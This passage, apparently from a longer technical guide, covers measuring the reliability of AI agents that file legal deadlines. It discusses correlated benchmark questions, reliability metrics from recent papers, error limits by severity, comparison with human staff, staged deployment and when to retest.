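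*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each rule and measured a correlation of about 0.9 between results on questions from the same rule. Its thousands of questions therefore gave only as much information as 127 to 133 independent ones. Accounting for the correlation widened the margin of error for a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate the three leading models.

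Repeated runs of one case are near-copies too. For M cases with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score as:

variance = (τ² + w/N) ÷ M

τ² measures how much the success rate differs between cases, and w how much results vary between runs of the same case. Extra runs shrink only w/N, while extra cases shrink everything.

Suppose an agent always succeeds on 80% of cases and succeeds half the time on the other 20%, so that the variance between cases (τ²) is 0.04 and the average variance between runs of the same case (w) is 0.05. With 1,000 runs spread evenly over 50 cases, the standard error of its average success rate is 2.9 percentage points. With one run on each of 1,000 cases, it is 0.9 points. Repeated runs are necessary to measure pass^k, but estimating the error rate precisely requires many separate matters. Benchmarks often fall short of this. *How Many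 Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that many draw on only two to ten sources.

### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four questions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures:

| Property | Question | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs go the same way? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
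| Robustness | Does the agent cope with changed conditions? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, and a combined score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of runs without violations, severity of violations |

The first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months. The most recent include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, five times each.

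Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which shows their results, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The overall score excludes safety because averaging could obscure rare disasters.

Part of the contrast comes from how the scores are calculated. Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs of a task. Four successes in five give 0.36, but five failures in five give a perfect 1. The least accurate model scored 0.80. Robustness compares an agent's accuracy under disturbance with its own normal accuracy, so a weak agent can score well on it too. Reliability therefore had less room to rise than accuracy, and a developer shouldn't read 0.87 as a success rate.

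The separate measures are more useful for deciding whether to deploy. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The most accurate model on the tracker scored 0.54, so telling it to ask when unsure would catch few of its errors. Most models coped well with tool faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

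### A limit for each kind of error

An average failure rate counts a notice filed a day late the same as a needless question. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. A developer can choose an acceptable loss and divide it by the average severity to get the highest acceptable error rate.

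The table shows this for the Los Angeles appeal. It uses the losses assumed in the section on acting, holding or asking, with an acceptable average loss of 20 per filing from each kind of error. The other assumptions are that one filing in 20 needs a question, and that failing to ask leads to an average loss of 20,000, which allows for some guesses turning out right.

| Error | Loss | Limit | Clean independent tests needed |
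|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong late: the notice misses the cut-off | 200,000 | 0.01% of filings | 30,000 |
| Wrong early: the agent files a notice that should have waited | 2,000 | 1% of filings | 300 |
| Needless hold: the agent asks about a filing it could have made | 50 | 10% of such filings | 30 |
| Missed escalation: the agent acts when it should have asked | 20,000 | 2% of cases that need a question | 150 |

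Judged on financial cost alone, needless holds would be acceptable in 40% of cases, but reviewers who get too many questions may stop reading them closely. Since some needless holds are likely, a more practical test is to allow at most four in 100 cases, which also keeps the upper limit on the estimated rate below 10%. A hold that lasts past the cut-off counts as a "wrong late" error. For a large payment, the strictest limit should apply to paying the wrong account.

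An agent can meet one limit and fail another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on analysis tasks in which the right decision was to go ahead, divert or stop, and reported each agent's pass^3, the share of tasks it got right on all three runs. GPT-6 Astra was consistent on tasks that called for stopping. But 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on tasks that called for diverting. In AGENTABSTAIN, models failed about 41% of the tasks that called for holding, far above the 2% in the table.

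Few developers can run 30,000 independent tests on real case files, but a safeguard can partly make up for running fewer. Suppose 3,000 tests without a miss show that the agent misses fewer than 0.1% of cut-offs, and a separate calendar alert catches all 30 planted errors, which suggests that it misses fewer than 10% of errors. Together they would miss roughly 0.01% of cut-offs.

This multiplication works only if the two fail independently. Pan and colleagues warn against assuming independence, and cite evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. The alert's date should therefore come from a separate reading of the docket.

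### How often people miss deadlines

People might not meet a limit of 0.01% either, but published figures don't show how often they miss deadlines. Legal malpractice claims include only cases where a client suffered a loss and took action. They leave out late filings that a court excused, and they don't show how many deadlines lawyers met.

Data on self-driving cars show how much the missing total matters. Pan and colleagues compared how often test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo recorded 224 such events and Zoox 58, but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles was about seven times Waymo's (0.593 versus 0.083).

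The UK immigration tribunal's figures include a total, but the 3% and 9% combine late cases with invalid ones, and a person may file late for reasons unrelated to counting days. The rate also tripled in about two years, which makes it an unreliable standard for judging software.

It is better to compare the agent with the firm's own staff on the same deadlines, although this takes a large sample. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1% and 0.5%. Over 1,000 deadlines, staff with the higher rate would make about ten errors and an agent with the lower rate about five. But if the two were equally accurate and made 15 errors between them, the staff would still make ten or more of those errors about 15% of the time by chance.

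### Releasing the agent in stages

Pan and colleagues note that most studies of agents use simulated tasks or invented faults, which can show how agents fail but not how often they will fail in practice. They recommend starting with tasks that a person confirms and blocking irreversible actions until the safeguards have worked in real conditions.

The agent should begin by giving advice only. It proposes the last day to file and gives its evidence. A lawyer who has already worked out the date compares the two dates and files the notice. This stage shows whether the agent's records are clear enough to check.

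Next, the agent runs in parallel with the firm's existing calendar system. Each produces a deadline without access to the other's answer, and the agent submits its notices only to a test portal. When the dates differ, someone who produced neither checks the documents and records which was wrong. That person also checks a sample of matching dates, since both can be wrong. The firm learns its own human error rate as well as the agent's.

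At 50 deadlines a month, the firm needs six months to collect 300 error-free results and five years to collect 3,000. Parallel running is therefore practical for establishing the 1% limit but not the 0.1% limit that the safeguard calculation requires. The firm has to get the remaining results from past matters or reduce the harm an error can do.

In the third stage, limited authority, the firm might let the agent file notices of appeal in one court, when the user has authorised it, and require it to finish a week before the last day. If the agent then calculates a deadline one day late, the mistake does no harm, but the firm should still count it as an error and return the agent to parallel running until it has found the cause. The agent gains authority for one kind of action at a time, since a good record on appeals is little evidence that it will handle payments correctly.

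Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable without supervision.

### When to test again

Test results apply to one configuration. According to Pan and colleagues, a change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow can make the earlier evidence invalid, and the developer should record the change and retest whatever it affects. For a deadline-bound agent, that means:

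| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model, including an update by the supplier | Everything that involves the model, then parallel running |
| New instructions | Reading tests, reworded requests, and the paired cases for acting and holding |
| New portal or tool | Full runs up to the cut-off, including timeouts and retries |
| Changed holiday list | Date engine tests near the affected days, in both directions |
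| New time zone database | Cut-off conversions for the affected places |
| Amended law or court rule | New answer keys, and a boundary sweep around the date the change takes effect |

Frequent model changes make it hard to build a long error-free record. If the firm replaces the model every three months, each model handles only 150 deadlines in parallel running, and even if it makes no errors, its true error rate could still be 2%. Evidence about the date engine still applies after the model changes, which is another reason to keep the calculation in code.

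Rabanser and colleagues also recommend retesting at regular intervals, because an agent's environment can change even if the firm doesn't change the agent. For example, a court may redesign its docket page, and the agent may start reading the wrong column.

Passing the new tests doesn't correct dates that are already in the calendar. After a change to the holiday list, the time zone database or the law, the host system should recompute every open deadline with both the old and new versions and send each difference to a person, starting with the deadlines that have moved earlier.
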